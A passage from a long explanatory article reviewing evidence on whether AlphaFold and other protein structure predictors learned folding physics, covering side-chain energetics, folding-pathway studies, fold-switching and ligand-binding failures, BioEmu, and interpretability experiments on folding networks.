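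*Dissecting AlphaFold's Capabilities with Limited Sequence Information* tested how AlphaFold handles good templates when it has no alignment. AlphaFold could recover the correct structure from some deliberately damaged templates, which supports the idea that it learned an energy function, but this function seemed to work best for local interactions. AlphaFold also needed the first side-chain carbon of each residue to be in a physically possible position, and this is the only side-chain atom that Roney and Ovchinnikov left in their decoys.

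### Side chains

Hydrogen bonds, contacts between charges and much of the tight packing in a protein's core involve side chains. The decoy test removed nearly all of the side chains, so it couldn't show whether AlphaFold 2 gets these interactions right.

Researchers at Stanford University examined them directly in *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold* (2025). They analysed more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures, using both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. The frequency of an arrangement is informative because, at a fixed temperature, low-energy arrangements occur more often:

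p₁ ÷ p₂ = e^(−(E₁ − E₂)/kT).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of two arrangements of the same atoms, and E₁ and E₂ are their energies. At 25 °C, an arrangement that is 1.4 kcal/mol lower in energy than another should occur about ten times as often. If a network produces the right arrangements in the wrong proportions, it has learned which arrangements have low energy but not the values of those energies.

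The evaluation broadly found that both versions of AlphaFold captured basic energetic principles, but that their preferences for particular arrangements of both bonded and non-bonded atoms were consistently biased. In nearly a third of the interactions between side chains, AlphaFold paired a side chain with the wrong partner.

AlphaFold's median backbone error at CASP14 was below 1 Å, but its structures could still get many side-chain interactions wrong. GDT_TS uses one backbone atom per residue, so a model can score above 90 with many of its side chains pointing the wrong way. An interaction also needs both partners in place. If, for illustration, 82 percent of side chains are in the right position and errors are independent, both partners are right in 0.82 × 0.82 = 67 percent of pairs, and about a third of the interactions are wrong.

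These errors matter for a theory of folding because proteins are stable only by a small margin, and a function that misplaces a third of the side-chain contacts can't be relied on to calculate it. The function could still rank backbones very well, because a wrong backbone usually has much larger faults, such as water-avoiding residues on the surface.

The evaluation also generated many AlphaFold 3 structures for the same protein and found that they did not reproduce the range of shapes seen in experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 to match individual structures, not to produce each shape as often as it occurs in nature, so its random starting points need not produce that range.

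### Eight predictors against chain length

Folding pathways need a separate test. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compiles experimental folding data on 170 proteins. Ninety are two-state folders, which fold in a single step, and 80 are multistate folders, which pass through at least one partly folded intermediate.

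The group modified seven prediction programs to save their intermediate structures. Rosetta and SAINT2 assemble fragments. Four others, including EVfold, adjust a chain step by step to fit predicted contacts or distances. EVfold gets its contacts from a Potts model. The seventh, RoseTTAFold, is a neural network from David Baker's group with a design related to AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind supplied AlphaFold 2's block-by-block trajectories.

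For each trajectory, the researchers tracked when each pair of helices or strands formed its native contacts. They classed a trajectory as two-state if all the pairs came together at about the same time, and as multistate if the contacts formed in separate bursts. The share of two-state trajectories was the program's score for that protein.

They summarised the results with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen two-state folder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen multistate folder. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, they made the same prediction from chain length alone.

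| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chain length | 0.739 |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.675 |
| trRosetta | 0.654 |
| RaptorX | 0.626 |
| SAINT2 | 0.608 |
| EVfold | 0.605 |
| DMPfold | 0.594 |
| Rosetta | 0.560 |

These figures come from 10 trajectories per protein. Running five of the programs 200 times did not raise any of their scores above 0.67. All seven programs did better than guessing, so their trajectories contain some information about folding, but the number of residues alone was a better predictor.

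Outeiral and colleagues had only one AlphaFold 2 trajectory per protein, which gives a yes or no rather than a graded score, so they could not calculate a comparable AUROC. AlphaFold 2's accuracy was 0.613, close to RoseTTAFold's and below the 0.656 for a rule based on chain length. This comparison is rough because they fitted the length rule to part of the data, while AlphaFold 2's answers needed no fitting.

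Folding rates gave a similar result. In a realistic trajectory, slow-folding proteins should fold later. Across 79 two-state folders, the moment of folding in AlphaFold 2's trajectories had a correlation of −0.23 with the logarithm of the folding rate. The sign is right, but the correlation is weak, and one trajectory per protein was too little data to establish that it was real. The correlations for EVfold and Rosetta had the wrong sign. Chain length again predicted folding rate better than any of the programs. It also did better than contact order, although Plaxco, Simons and Baker had found contact order to be the better predictor in 1998, with about a sixth as many proteins.

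The group then checked the intermediates against data from hydrogen–deuterium exchange. Chemists put a protein in heavy water, where hydrogen atoms in exposed parts of the chain swap with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Folded parts are protected, so the pattern shows which helices and strands have already formed. For the 11 proteins with such data, only EVfold predicted which pairs were in contact better than a coin toss, with an accuracy of 0.540 compared with 0.502, and RoseTTAFold did worse than chance.

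AlphaFold 2 also did poorly. The overlap between predicted and observed contacts is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has ten contacts and they share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.11. For seven of nine proteins, AlphaFold 2's overlap was around 0.1. The other two were the smallest proteins, which have the fewest contacts to predict. Separate runs of the same program on the same protein also predicted different intermediates, again with an average overlap of about 0.1.

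Many of the intermediate structures were also physically impossible. Between 30 and 40 percent of those from AlphaFold 2 had too many overlapping atoms, and the figure was above 80 percent for both DMPfold and EVfold.

This is strong evidence that the programs' steps are not folding pathways, but nobody designed them to be. A program's weights can encode a great deal about the forces in a protein even if the program takes an unphysical route to the answer. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what the weights contain than the paper's title suggests. Outeiral and colleagues also acknowledge that the experimental labels are uncertain. Laboratories disagree about how some proteins fold, including ubiquitin, and the way a protein folds can change with temperature or acidity.

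### AlphaFold 2 without an alignment

Chang and Perez (2024), in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, also looked for pathways, by giving AlphaFold 2 a single sequence with no alignment or template. They used each predicted structure as input for the next prediction, and repeated this until the structure and the confidence scores stopped changing. Without coevolutionary information about the final structure, the network had to build it up over many rounds.

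The first tests used six small proteins whose folding researchers have studied closely. Two of them, protein G and protein L, have nearly the same shape, with a hairpin (two strands joined by a turn) at each end of the chain and a helix in between. Experiments show that protein G forms the hairpin at the end of its chain first, while protein L starts with the one at the beginning. AlphaFold 2 built the hairpins in the same order as in the experiments. It also got the order right for a redesigned protein G, in which a few mutations make the hairpin at the beginning more stable and reverse the order. A redesigned protein L kept the order of the original.

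Either hairpin could form first, so guessing would get all four right one time in 16, or one time in eight if the two versions of protein L count as one case. The two protein G variants are the most persuasive evidence because they have the same final shape, and a network that had only memorised that shape would not be expected to build them in different orders.

The other two proteins were ubiquitin and a small domain called SH3. In both, the parts that form early in experiments also appeared early in AlphaFold 2's predictions. In fibronectin, a longer protein whose four domains fold largely independently, the domain that came together last in the predictions was the least stable in the laboratory, at 1.2 kcal/mol compared with 6.1 for its neighbour.

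In all six small proteins, contacts between residues close together in the chain appeared before contacts between residues far apart in it. Chang and Perez call this "local first, global later" and regard it as a folding principle that AlphaFold 2 has learned. But one would also expect this order from a network that is good at local interactions and needs several rounds to work out the rest.

The method often failed. Chang and Perez ran it on 7,418 proteins from the PDB, for up to 500 rounds each, and counted a run as successful if any structure came within 3 Å of the native state. It succeeded for about 20 percent of proteins under 50 residues and fewer than 5 percent of those over 100. It also failed for most proteins with the same folds as ubiquitin and SH3. A failed prediction contains no pathway to the native state, so the method is of little use for most proteins.

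AlphaFold 2 also formed helices too early, usually making them in the first rounds and keeping them, whereas in molecular dynamics simulations of these proteins most helices form and melt repeatedly until they pack against something. When Chang and Perez replaced the natural sequences with computer-designed ones for the same shapes, most went straight to the final structure, even where the researchers expected intermediates.

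### Why both results could hold

The two studies examined different intermediate structures. Outeiral and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 an alignment, with which it can reach nearly the final shape within a few Evoformer blocks. The later blocks mostly adjust that shape, and there is little reason for the order of the adjustments to match the order of folding. Chang and Perez removed the alignment, so their structures depended more on which pieces of the sequence looked stable by themselves. In many small proteins, the pieces that are stable by themselves fold first.

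The two tests also required different knowledge. Getting the order of two hairpins right requires some idea of which one is more stable. Telling a two-state folder from a multistate folder requires knowing whether a partly folded shape lasts long enough to detect, which depends on the heights of the energy barriers on either side of it. AlphaFold 2 could have learned a fair amount about local stability and almost nothing about barriers. This would also account for the weak signal that Outeiral and colleagues found.

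The evidence also differs in quality. Outeiral and colleagues applied fixed rules to 170 proteins and compared the results with a simple baseline. Chang and Perez judged a handful of well-known proteins by eye against descriptions in the literature, and they say that no single measure exists for this. A fair test would be to run their method on all the proteins with exchange data and compare it with a crude rule, such as assuming that the contacts nearest along the chain form first. If AlphaFold 2 did no better than that rule, the agreement on six proteins would be much weaker evidence. Until then, it is reasonable to use the method as they suggest, to generate hypotheses about intermediates and to decide where to place probes in an experiment.

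### The missing structures

Structures of folding intermediates would make the dispute easier to settle, but nearly all the structures in the PDB are native states. Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026), in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, searched the literature for structures of intermediates and found six studies, each covering two to four intermediates of one protein. Intermediates rarely crystallise, and many last less than a second. Other folding data are more plentiful but much coarser. One database has folding rates for 141 proteins, and another has hydrogen-exchange data for 57.

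Four of the six studies concern proteins that a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, is still building. By one estimate, about a third of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* fold at least one domain at this stage. Wells and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequences of these unfinished proteins and compared its predictions with experiment. The TM-scores were between 0.80 and 0.96 for native structures, but below 0.5, which means the wrong fold, for 9 of the 11 non-native structures.

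For one protein, AlphaFold 2 predicted much the same shape for the unfinished chain as that stretch has in the finished protein. It seems to have filled in a familiar fold, even though the rest of the chain, which holds that fold together, did not yet exist. This did not happen for another protein, and with so few cases it isn't clear how general the tendency is. AlphaFold 2 also had no information about the ribosome, which can affect the shape of a chain attached to it.

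With so little data to train on, newer programs get information about pathways from other sources. In *FoldPAthreader*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assumed that the parts of a protein that have changed least during evolution fold first. They found those parts by comparing AlphaFold 2's prediction with thousands of similar structures in the AlphaFold database. The predicted order agreed with experiments for 21 of 30 proteins, and coin flips would produce at least that many matches about 2 percent of the time. The order came from the assumption about evolution, applied to structures that AlphaFold supplied. The test was simple, since the experimental data recorded only which region folded early and which late.

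*Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FoldScape, a network trained on simulations. Given a sequence and the fraction of native contacts that should have formed, it produces matching structures. For 20 human proteins, its structures covered 72 percent of the range of that fraction, while repeated AlphaFold 3 runs covered 5 percent. AlphaFold 3's low coverage confirms that it returns little except folded proteins. FoldScape's high coverage shows that its structures are varied, not that they are correct. Some of its training simulations also used Gō models, which take the native contacts as given. The group did not check whether the 20 proteins had relatives in the training data.

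### What a scoring function would tell a folding theorist

If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right that AlphaFold 2 contains a good function for scoring structures, a theorist could use it to reject bad models and to design proteins. When Roney and Ovchinnikov used AlphaFold 2 to choose sequences for given backbones, around 30 percent of the residues matched the natural protein. The function could also give a quick guess at which parts of a chain hold together on their own. Its existence would show that the fit between a sequence and its native backbone is regular enough for a network to learn from the structures in the PDB.

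But a good ranking doesn't determine energies. Suppose S is a positive score that orders a protein's decoys with a correlation of 0.925. Then S³ puts them in exactly the same order and has the same correlation, yet the gaps between the decoys are completely different. Folding speed depends on those gaps. In the usual approximation, the rate is

k = k₀ e^(−ΔG/kT),

where ΔG is the height of the free-energy barrier between the unfolded and folded states and k₀ is the rate with no barrier. An extra 1.4 kcal/mol slows folding tenfold. Many different energy functions would pass the decoy test equally well, and each would predict different folding rates.

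A score that evaluates one shape at a time also leaves out the entropy of the unfolded chain. AlphaFold 2 doesn't take temperature as an input, so it can't predict the temperature at which a protein melts.

Theorists also disagree about the folding mechanism. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) contrasts the funnel model, in which a chain can fold by many routes, with the foldon model, in which units of a few tens of residues fold in a strict order. The "local first, global later" pattern fits both. Choosing between them requires knowing whether different copies of the same chain take the same route, and a ranking of finished structures doesn't contain that information.

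AlphaFold's weights may encode more than its ordinary predictions show. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) reports that altering the weights makes the network produce shapes of ubiquitin that match its known range of movement. Nourmohammad and colleagues hope researchers can make the learned physics explicit, because explicit rules could be used to solve problems beyond the one the network was trained on. So far the supposed energy function exists only within about 93 million weights, and experiments on outputs cannot show whether any of those weights represent hydrogen bonds, water or charge.

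## Where structure predictors fail

Nobody can predict AlphaFold's mistakes from its weights. Researchers find them by running it on an unusual kind of protein and comparing the output with experiments. Each kind of failure raises the question of whether a theory of folding would have caught the error, and whether today's physics-based methods would have.

### Proteins with two folds

Perhaps 4 to 5 percent of proteins can switch between two folds, according to Lee and Porter's *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026). One example is RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes the cell reads. While RfaH is inactive, the domain at the end of its chain is a bundle of helices. When RfaH binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies it, the same domain refolds into a β-sheet. Given the sequence of a fold-switching protein,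 AlphaFold usually returns one of the two folds and gives no sign that there is another.

To measure how often this happens, Chakravarty and colleagues in Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health collected 92 proteins with two experimentally determined folds. Both folds of every protein were in the PDB before DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 that the group used. They counted a method as successful on a protein only if it produced both folds. They scored the region that changes fold separately, because a good match elsewhere can hide an error there.

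| Method | What it does | Both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Standard run, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2 for complexes | Adds partner proteins | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Adds partner proteins, DNA, ions and other molecules | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | Masks some columns of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster | Runs AlphaFold 2 on groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods together | More than 280,000 structures | 32 |

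A lack of evolutionary information doesn't explain most of the misses. For 56 of the proteins, another method had found coevolution supporting both folds in the alignment, but AlphaFold 2 still missed one fold in 35 of them.

The group also tried seven proteins whose second structure was not available in the PDB when DeepMind trained the networks. The prediction succeeded only for the protein whose switching domain was closest in sequence to that of the well-studied RfaH. If the true success rate were still 35 percent, seven attempts would yield at most one success about a quarter of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that the training data matter.

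### Right answers from memory

Better evidence comes from how AlphaFold reached some of its correct answers. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the switching domain of RfaH, with no alignment and a single pass through the network. All 25 models were helical bundles. But in experiments, this domain by itself folds into a β-sheet, and it forms helices only when the rest of RfaH holds them in place. The network had probably stored the helical shape from the PDB and produced it for a sequence it recognised.

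With the full protein and an alignment, the first pass gave the β-sheet, and the domain became more helical with each round of recycling. To check whether the alignment had caused the change, the group used each round's version of the alignment in a fresh, single-pass run, which gave a β-sheet every time. So the correct structure for inactive RfaH didn't come from the coevolution in its alignment.

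A network that had learned the physics could predict a structure correctly from a single sequence, so a correct prediction isn't always a sign of memorisation. Learned physics is a harder explanation to defend for the RfaH result, because the prediction was wrong for the molecule the group entered.

Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, dispute how much memory matters. Out of 345 groups of related sequences, they found 12 from which AlphaFold 2 predicted an experimentally observed fold of RfaH or of another switching protein, Mad2, at least half the time. AlphaFold 2 predicted these folds less often when they shuffled the columns of the groups' alignments, which should remove coevolution.

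Lee and Porter replied using CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé trained without the alternative structures. CFold produced 1,200 structures from the 12 groups, and none matched experiment. It does predict one form of each protein correctly from a full alignment, so poor training alone doesn't explain the failure. Both sides could be partly right, because coevolution in a small group of sequences may help AlphaFold choose between folds it has seen but not be enough to predict one it hasn't seen. CFold did better on less drastic changes, and found 57 percent of the alternative structures in Bryant and Noé's test.

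Fold-switching proteins also weaken the case for a learned energy function. Chakravarty and colleagues applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to pairs of folds, and it picked the more stable one half the time, the same as guessing. This test is much harder than ranking decoys, because most decoys have obvious faults, while both folds of a switching protein are well packed and may differ little in energy.

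Fold switching is consistent with Anfinsen's hypothesis, under which the native state depends on the surroundings. A theory that gave accurate free energies in each environment would make it possible to catch these errors, but current simulations wouldn't. Fold switching usually takes seconds or longer, and Lee and Porter report that simulations have explored the route between two known folds but have never found a new second fold. Several simulations of the isolated RfaH domain even produced the helical shape, the same mistake AlphaFold made.

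### Too few relatives, or the wrong ones

When a protein has few relatives, AlphaFold 2's confidence usually drops along with its accuracy, which warns the user. In the tests on RfaH's relatives, AF-cluster often used 10 sequences or fewer, far fewer than the 30 or so needed for reliable predictions. It produced both folds for four of the five relatives that switch, but with an average pLDDT of 50 or less for the helical form. It also produced helices, again with low confidence, for two relatives that experiments indicate do not switch, so a biologist couldn't have used these results to tell the two groups apart.

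Predictors can also fail on a protein with many relatives if those relatives suggest the wrong structure. The human protein BCCIPα shares 80 percent of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different fold. Chakravarty and colleagues generated 3,755 structures for BCCIPα, of which 54 percent had the fold of BCCIPβ and none had the measured fold. BCCIPα was measured while attached to a partner protein, so it might take the predicted shape on its own, but supplying the partner did not correct the prediction. AlphaFold 2 and 3 make a similar error with pro-interleukin-18, the longer chain that cells cut to make the immune protein interleukin-18. They give it the structure of the finished protein, which is substantially different.

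A theory that worked from the sequence alone would avoid both problems because it wouldn't need related proteins. But simulation from sequence alone has so far worked mainly for small, fast-folding chains, like the 12 that Anton folded, and would be of little help with a protein the size of BCCIPα.

### Mutations that unfold a protein

If one residue in the core of a normal protein is replaced with a charged one, AlphaFold's prediction will often barely change, even if the real protein unfolds. The database search finds the same relatives, so the alignment is nearly identical. The training data also contained few unstable proteins. *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists insensitivity to mutations among AlphaFold's main limitations, although the paper promotes a competing method.

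The changes in stability can be large. In one small protein with the PDB code 2JWS, replacing the water-avoiding residue isoleucine with the negatively charged aspartate, in the middle helix, costs 2.9 kcal/mol of stability. Suppose a protein is stable by 2 kcal/mol, which is plausible for a small domain. At 25 °C the ratio of folded to unfolded chains is

e^(2/0.593) ≈ 29,

so about 97 percent are folded. After losing 2.9 kcal/mol the ratio is e^(−0.9/0.593) ≈ 0.22, and only 18 percent are. A structure predictor that returns the folded shape is then describing a minority of the molecules.

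Existing knowledge of folding was enough to avoid this error, since a chemist would expect a charge buried in a protein's core to destabilize it. Rosetta's energy function, which includes such effects, also did better than AlphaFold 2's confidence score on the β-lactamase mutations.

### Disordered chains

AlphaFold 2 returns one set of coordinates even for a disordered protein. The pLDDT is usually low along the disordered stretch, and biologists have learned to read this as a sign of disorder. But Lee and Porter cite work showing that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence that some disordered chains with repeating sequences fold into β-solenoids, in which strands wind in a regular coil. They suspect that the network associates a few features of the repeats with real solenoids in the PDB.

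Simulation is not a reliable check here because force fields disagree about disordered proteins. When Microsoft researchers simulated complexin II, a 134-residue disordered protein from nerve cells, one version of the AMBER force field gave a rigid, compact shape and another tended to break up helices that the real protein has. The runs were also too short to be conclusive.

### Binding sites that physics rules out

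AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models by damaging the binding site. Their first example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to most processes in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in the enzyme help hold it.

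The researchers made three versions of the protein. In each, they changed all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. In the first, they used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the contacts. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and hydrophobic, to fill the space. In the third, they replaced each residue with one very different in size and polarity. They also ran simulations with an ordinary force field to estimate how often ATP would stay in each site.

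| Change to the 11 residues | Where the four models put ATP | Share of the time ATP is bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct site | 61 percent |
| All to glycine | Same site, nearly the same position | 42 percent |
| All to phenylalanine | Inside the site (two models) or shifted but still drawn to it (two) | 0 percent |
| Each to a very different residue | Original site | 0 percent |

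Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models, because ATP also stayed bound much of the time in the simulation, held by contacts with the protein's backbone.

The models' training data included CDK2 bound to ATP. The group repeated the test on a complex that was not in the training data, the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models put the inhibitor in almost the same place however the group changed the binding site. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, never placed it correctly.

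They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 78 percent of cases when the protein was unaltered. After the changes, it still put the ligand in that position in 42 to 52 percent of cases, more than half of those it had originally predicted correctly, even though the binding site was gone.

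Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to a glucose molecule one at a time. In simulation, the share of glucose that stayed bound fell from 91 percent to 81 percent after the first methyl group and to 6 percent after the second. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the binding site gradually, and Boltz-1 kept it near the site even after six. Chai-1 moved it out after the first, which Masters and colleagues treat as the right response, although their simulation suggests this was too early. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule away, so they both seem to have learned something about electrical repulsion.

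No experiment confirmed that the altered sites fail to bind, and a protein with 11 changed residues might not fold. But it would be very surprising if ATP fitted into a pocket full of phenylalanine. A force field detected this error, and a chemist could have found it by hand.

### Similarity to the training complexes

The same programs do very well on unaltered proteins. AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å in 80.5 percent of complexes in the PoseBusters test, and in 93.2 percent when the user specified the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The paper also reports continuing concern that the test complexes are too similar to the training ones.

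Another test, Runs N' Poses, scores how similar each of its complexes is to those in the training data. Masters and colleagues, who chose MEK1 from that set because of its low similarity, cite Runs N' Poses as evidence that co-folding models largely memorise ligands and do not generalise well to new ones. But they found no correlation between the number of similar training examples and how strongly a prediction resisted their changes to the binding site. A model can apparently ignore a damaged binding site whether or not its training data included many similar ones.

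How much these errors matter depends on the use, and a structure that is wrong in places can still be good enough to find a drug candidate. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes an earlier case in which AlphaFold 2's models looked worse than experimental structures for placing known ligands. But when chemists searched for new ligands, they found about as many, of similar quality, with either.

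### Adding motion and stability

The best reply to these results is that several of the failures come from training on single, stable structures, and that researchers can add other data. The leading example is BioEmu, a Microsoft network that samples many shapes of a protein. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes how BioEmu feeds AlphaFold 2's internal representation of a sequence to a diffusion model. The team trained BioEmu first on the AlphaFold database, then on molecular dynamics simulations, and finally on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability.

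The last stage of training is unusual because it uses stability measurements that come without structures. BioEmu quickly generates a batch of shapes for a sequence and counts how many are folded. If 60 percent are folded but the measured stability implies 90 percent, training adjusts the weights to bring the generated share closer to the measured one. BioEmu therefore learns about unfolded chains, which the PDB hardly covers.

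For small proteins, the model's predictions of stability were off by less than 0.9 kcal/mol on average. Its predictions of how much a single mutation changes stability were off by less than 0.8 kcal/mol on average, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For the aspartate mutation in 2JWS, it predicted a loss of 2.1 kcal/mol in stability and showed the affected region partly unfolding. It also predicted loose, spread-out shapes for most disordered proteins in a test set, matching experiments, although it had not been trained on any disordered proteins.

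BioEmu found 83 percent of the known structures in a set of proteins whose domains move. For pockets that open only to admit a ligand, it found the open form in 86 percent of cases but the closed, empty form in only 56 percent. Training only on proteins at most 40 percent similar to the test proteins gave about the same results, which is good evidence against simple memorisation.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested BioEmu independently in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*. For 39 of 50 proteins, its pattern of flexible and rigid regions agreed well with simulation. But for ten proteins that change shape on binding a ligand, most of its samples resembled the ligand-bound form, even though the empty form should be more stable without the ligand. The PDB and the AlphaFold database have the same bias, and later training hadn't removed it. In three proteins,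 BioEmu also couldn't separate mutations that drive cancer from harmless ones. That is a less direct test, since a mutation can cause cancer without much changing the range of shapes a protein takes.

BioEmu's first version handled only single chains, so it couldn't address the binding-site problem. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) extended it to complexes, nucleic acids and ligands. In one example, a weakly binding ligand was attached in some samples and drifting over the protein's surface in others, while a strong binder stayed in place in all of them. Because the model can represent an unbound ligand, it could get the damaged sites right, and repeating the CDK2 test on it would show whether it does.

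BioEmu2 sampled about half of the states that appear in simulations of proteins and protein complexes, with free-energy errors of 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol makes the predicted population ratio of two shapes wrong by a factor of about five. The original BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because the team has not yet trained BioEmu2 on the stability measurements. BioEmu2 also predicts how proteins move over time, but its developers say its rates for slow processes such as folding are not yet reliable.

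The failures have narrowed, most clearly for mutations in small proteins. Prediction of fold switching has improved less. Lee and Porter say that their group's newer method, CF-random, finds more of the known fold switchers, but that no predictor can yet reliably identify new ones from genome sequences. Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University told Chemistry World that she "wouldn't bet too staunchly against machine learning models in general". Progress since then supports her, although much of it depended on physics. BioEmu learned about motion from simulations that use force fields, and nobody had to turn what it learned into a readable theory.

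### What blind tests and confidence scores miss

Most CASP targets are proteins that hold one shape well enough for a laboratory to measure it, and tests of ligand binding use complexes that formed. If a mutation unfolds a protein or stops a ligand from binding, there is usually no structure to submit, so a test built from solved structures can't include such cases. The targets therefore don't represent every protein a biologist might enter into a predictor, even though the answers are kept secret. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between test cases and later use distribution shift. When the CASP organisers added proteins that change shape, AI models missed important changes, according to Lee and Porter.

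Confidence scores identify some of these failures. They tend to be low for proteins with few relatives and for most disordered chains. But they were high for the disordered repeats that AlphaFold 2 folded into solenoids, and for many ligands placed in binding sites that no longer existed. For fold-switching proteins, higher confidence went with worse predictions. About 30 percent of AF-cluster's structures matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70 percent of those it ranked highest. It found the less common fold of 18 proteins, but only 7 of these were among its high-confidence predictions.

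DeepMind trained its confidence scores on PDB structures, so they are best at recognising the kinds of error that occur there. BioEmu has no confidence score. Its developers would like to train one, but no equivalent of the PDB exists for the full range of shapes a protein takes.

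## What researchers find inside folding networks

Unusual inputs reveal a folding network's mistakes but give only limited evidence of the causes, so several groups have studied the network's internal activations. They record the activations while a network processes a protein, change some of them, and check what happens to the predicted structure. Most of their tools come from mechanistic interpretability research on language models.

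An earlier study, *ExplainableFold* (Tan and Zhang, 2023), imitated a laboratory method in which biologists delete or replace residues and see whether the fold survives. Without looking inside the network, its program searched for the smallest set of residues that it could mark as "unknown" to change AlphaFold 2's predicted fold, and the largest set that it could mark without changing the fold. This identifies the residues a prediction depends on, but not how the network uses them. AlphaFold's predictions also tend not to change in response to mutations that would unfold a real protein, so these may not be the residues the protein needs to fold.

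### Removing parts of the network

Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 each time they ablated part of it, so the remaining parts could learn to compensate. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, instead kept the trained weights and skipped one kind of component in all 48 Evoformer blocks. They tested OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, with DeepMind's weights on 154 proteins that the intact network predicts with a TM-score of at least 0.7.

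The largest drops in accuracy came from skipping the transition layers, small networks that process each cell of a table separately. Skipping those for the MSA representation lowered the median TM-score by 0.829, and skipping those for the pairwise representation lowered it by 0.765. Either change left almost nothing of the structure. Blanking the final pairwise representation also greatly damaged the predictions, while blanking the final MSA representation had little effect except in longer proteins.

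Column attention, which exchanges information between related sequences at each position, was the most important kind. When the researchers removed all the other kinds, the median loss was only 0.089. Triangle attention mattered little for most proteins. Skipping the simpler triangle update ruined some predictions and barely affected others, and skipping both triangle operations gave poor accuracy. Predictions for longer proteins depended more on column attention, but the correlation was only 0.40, so length explains a small part of the differences between proteins.

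A large loss doesn't show that the skipped part held the relevant knowledge. The later blocks were trained on activations that had passed through transition layers, so without those layers they may receive activations unlike any in their training. The study identifies the parts that the trained network can't do without, but other methods are needed to establish what those parts compute.

### Moving a hairpin into a helical protein

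Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output then takes on a property of the first input, the copied activations carried that property. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the folding trunks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, a model whose design follows AlphaFold 3. They studied how each network comes to predict one of two simple shapes, a hairpin or a pair of helices joined by a turn.

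The group ran a protein with a hairpin, the donor, through the network and saved its activations. They then ran a helical protein, the target, and replaced the activations for a stretch of 15 to 20 residues with those from the donor's hairpin. They did this in both the sequence representation, which has one vector per residue, and the pairwise representation. They also did the reverse, copying activations from helices into hairpin proteins. With 200 target proteins and ten donors for each stretch, they ran about 10,000 experiments. When they replaced the activations in all 48 blocks, the donor's shape appeared in the target about 40 percent of the time.

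In ESMFold, patching worked much better in the trunk than in the language model that feeds it or the structure module that follows it, where it rarely produced a hairpin. Replacing residues in the helical protein with the hairpin's sequence also produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk. The donor's activations already contained information from the rest of the donor protein, which may be why they were more effective than the sequence alone.

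To find out when the shape is determined, Lu and colleagues took the roughly 4,000 successful cases and overwrote one representation in one block at a time. Patches to the sequence representation worked only in about the first eight blocks. Patching the first block worked most often, in around 40 percent of these cases, or about 16 percent of the original 10,000. In ESMFold and OpenFold, patches to the pairwise representation began to work around block 25, and their success rate peaked near block 35. The information that determines whether a hairpin or a helix forms evidently moves from the sequence representation to the pairwise one.

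They confirmed the route by disabling the step that passes information from the sequence representation to the pairwise one. When they disabled it early in the trunk, hairpins almost never formed, but when they disabled it only after block 12, hairpins formed as before. Disabling the step that passes information from pairs to sequence made little difference, so the loss of hairpins wasn't just a result of damaging the network. Boltz-1 passes information from sequence to pairs only in its first four blocks, and those were the blocks that mattered. Because no sequence information later overwrites its pairwise representation, patching that representation worked almost anywhere in the trunk.

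### Charge in the early blocks

Patching shows where the information is but not what it consists of. A linear probe estimates a property from the activations by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some proteins and test the probe on others. If it works, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to use, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means pushing the activations along the direction that corresponds to the property and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

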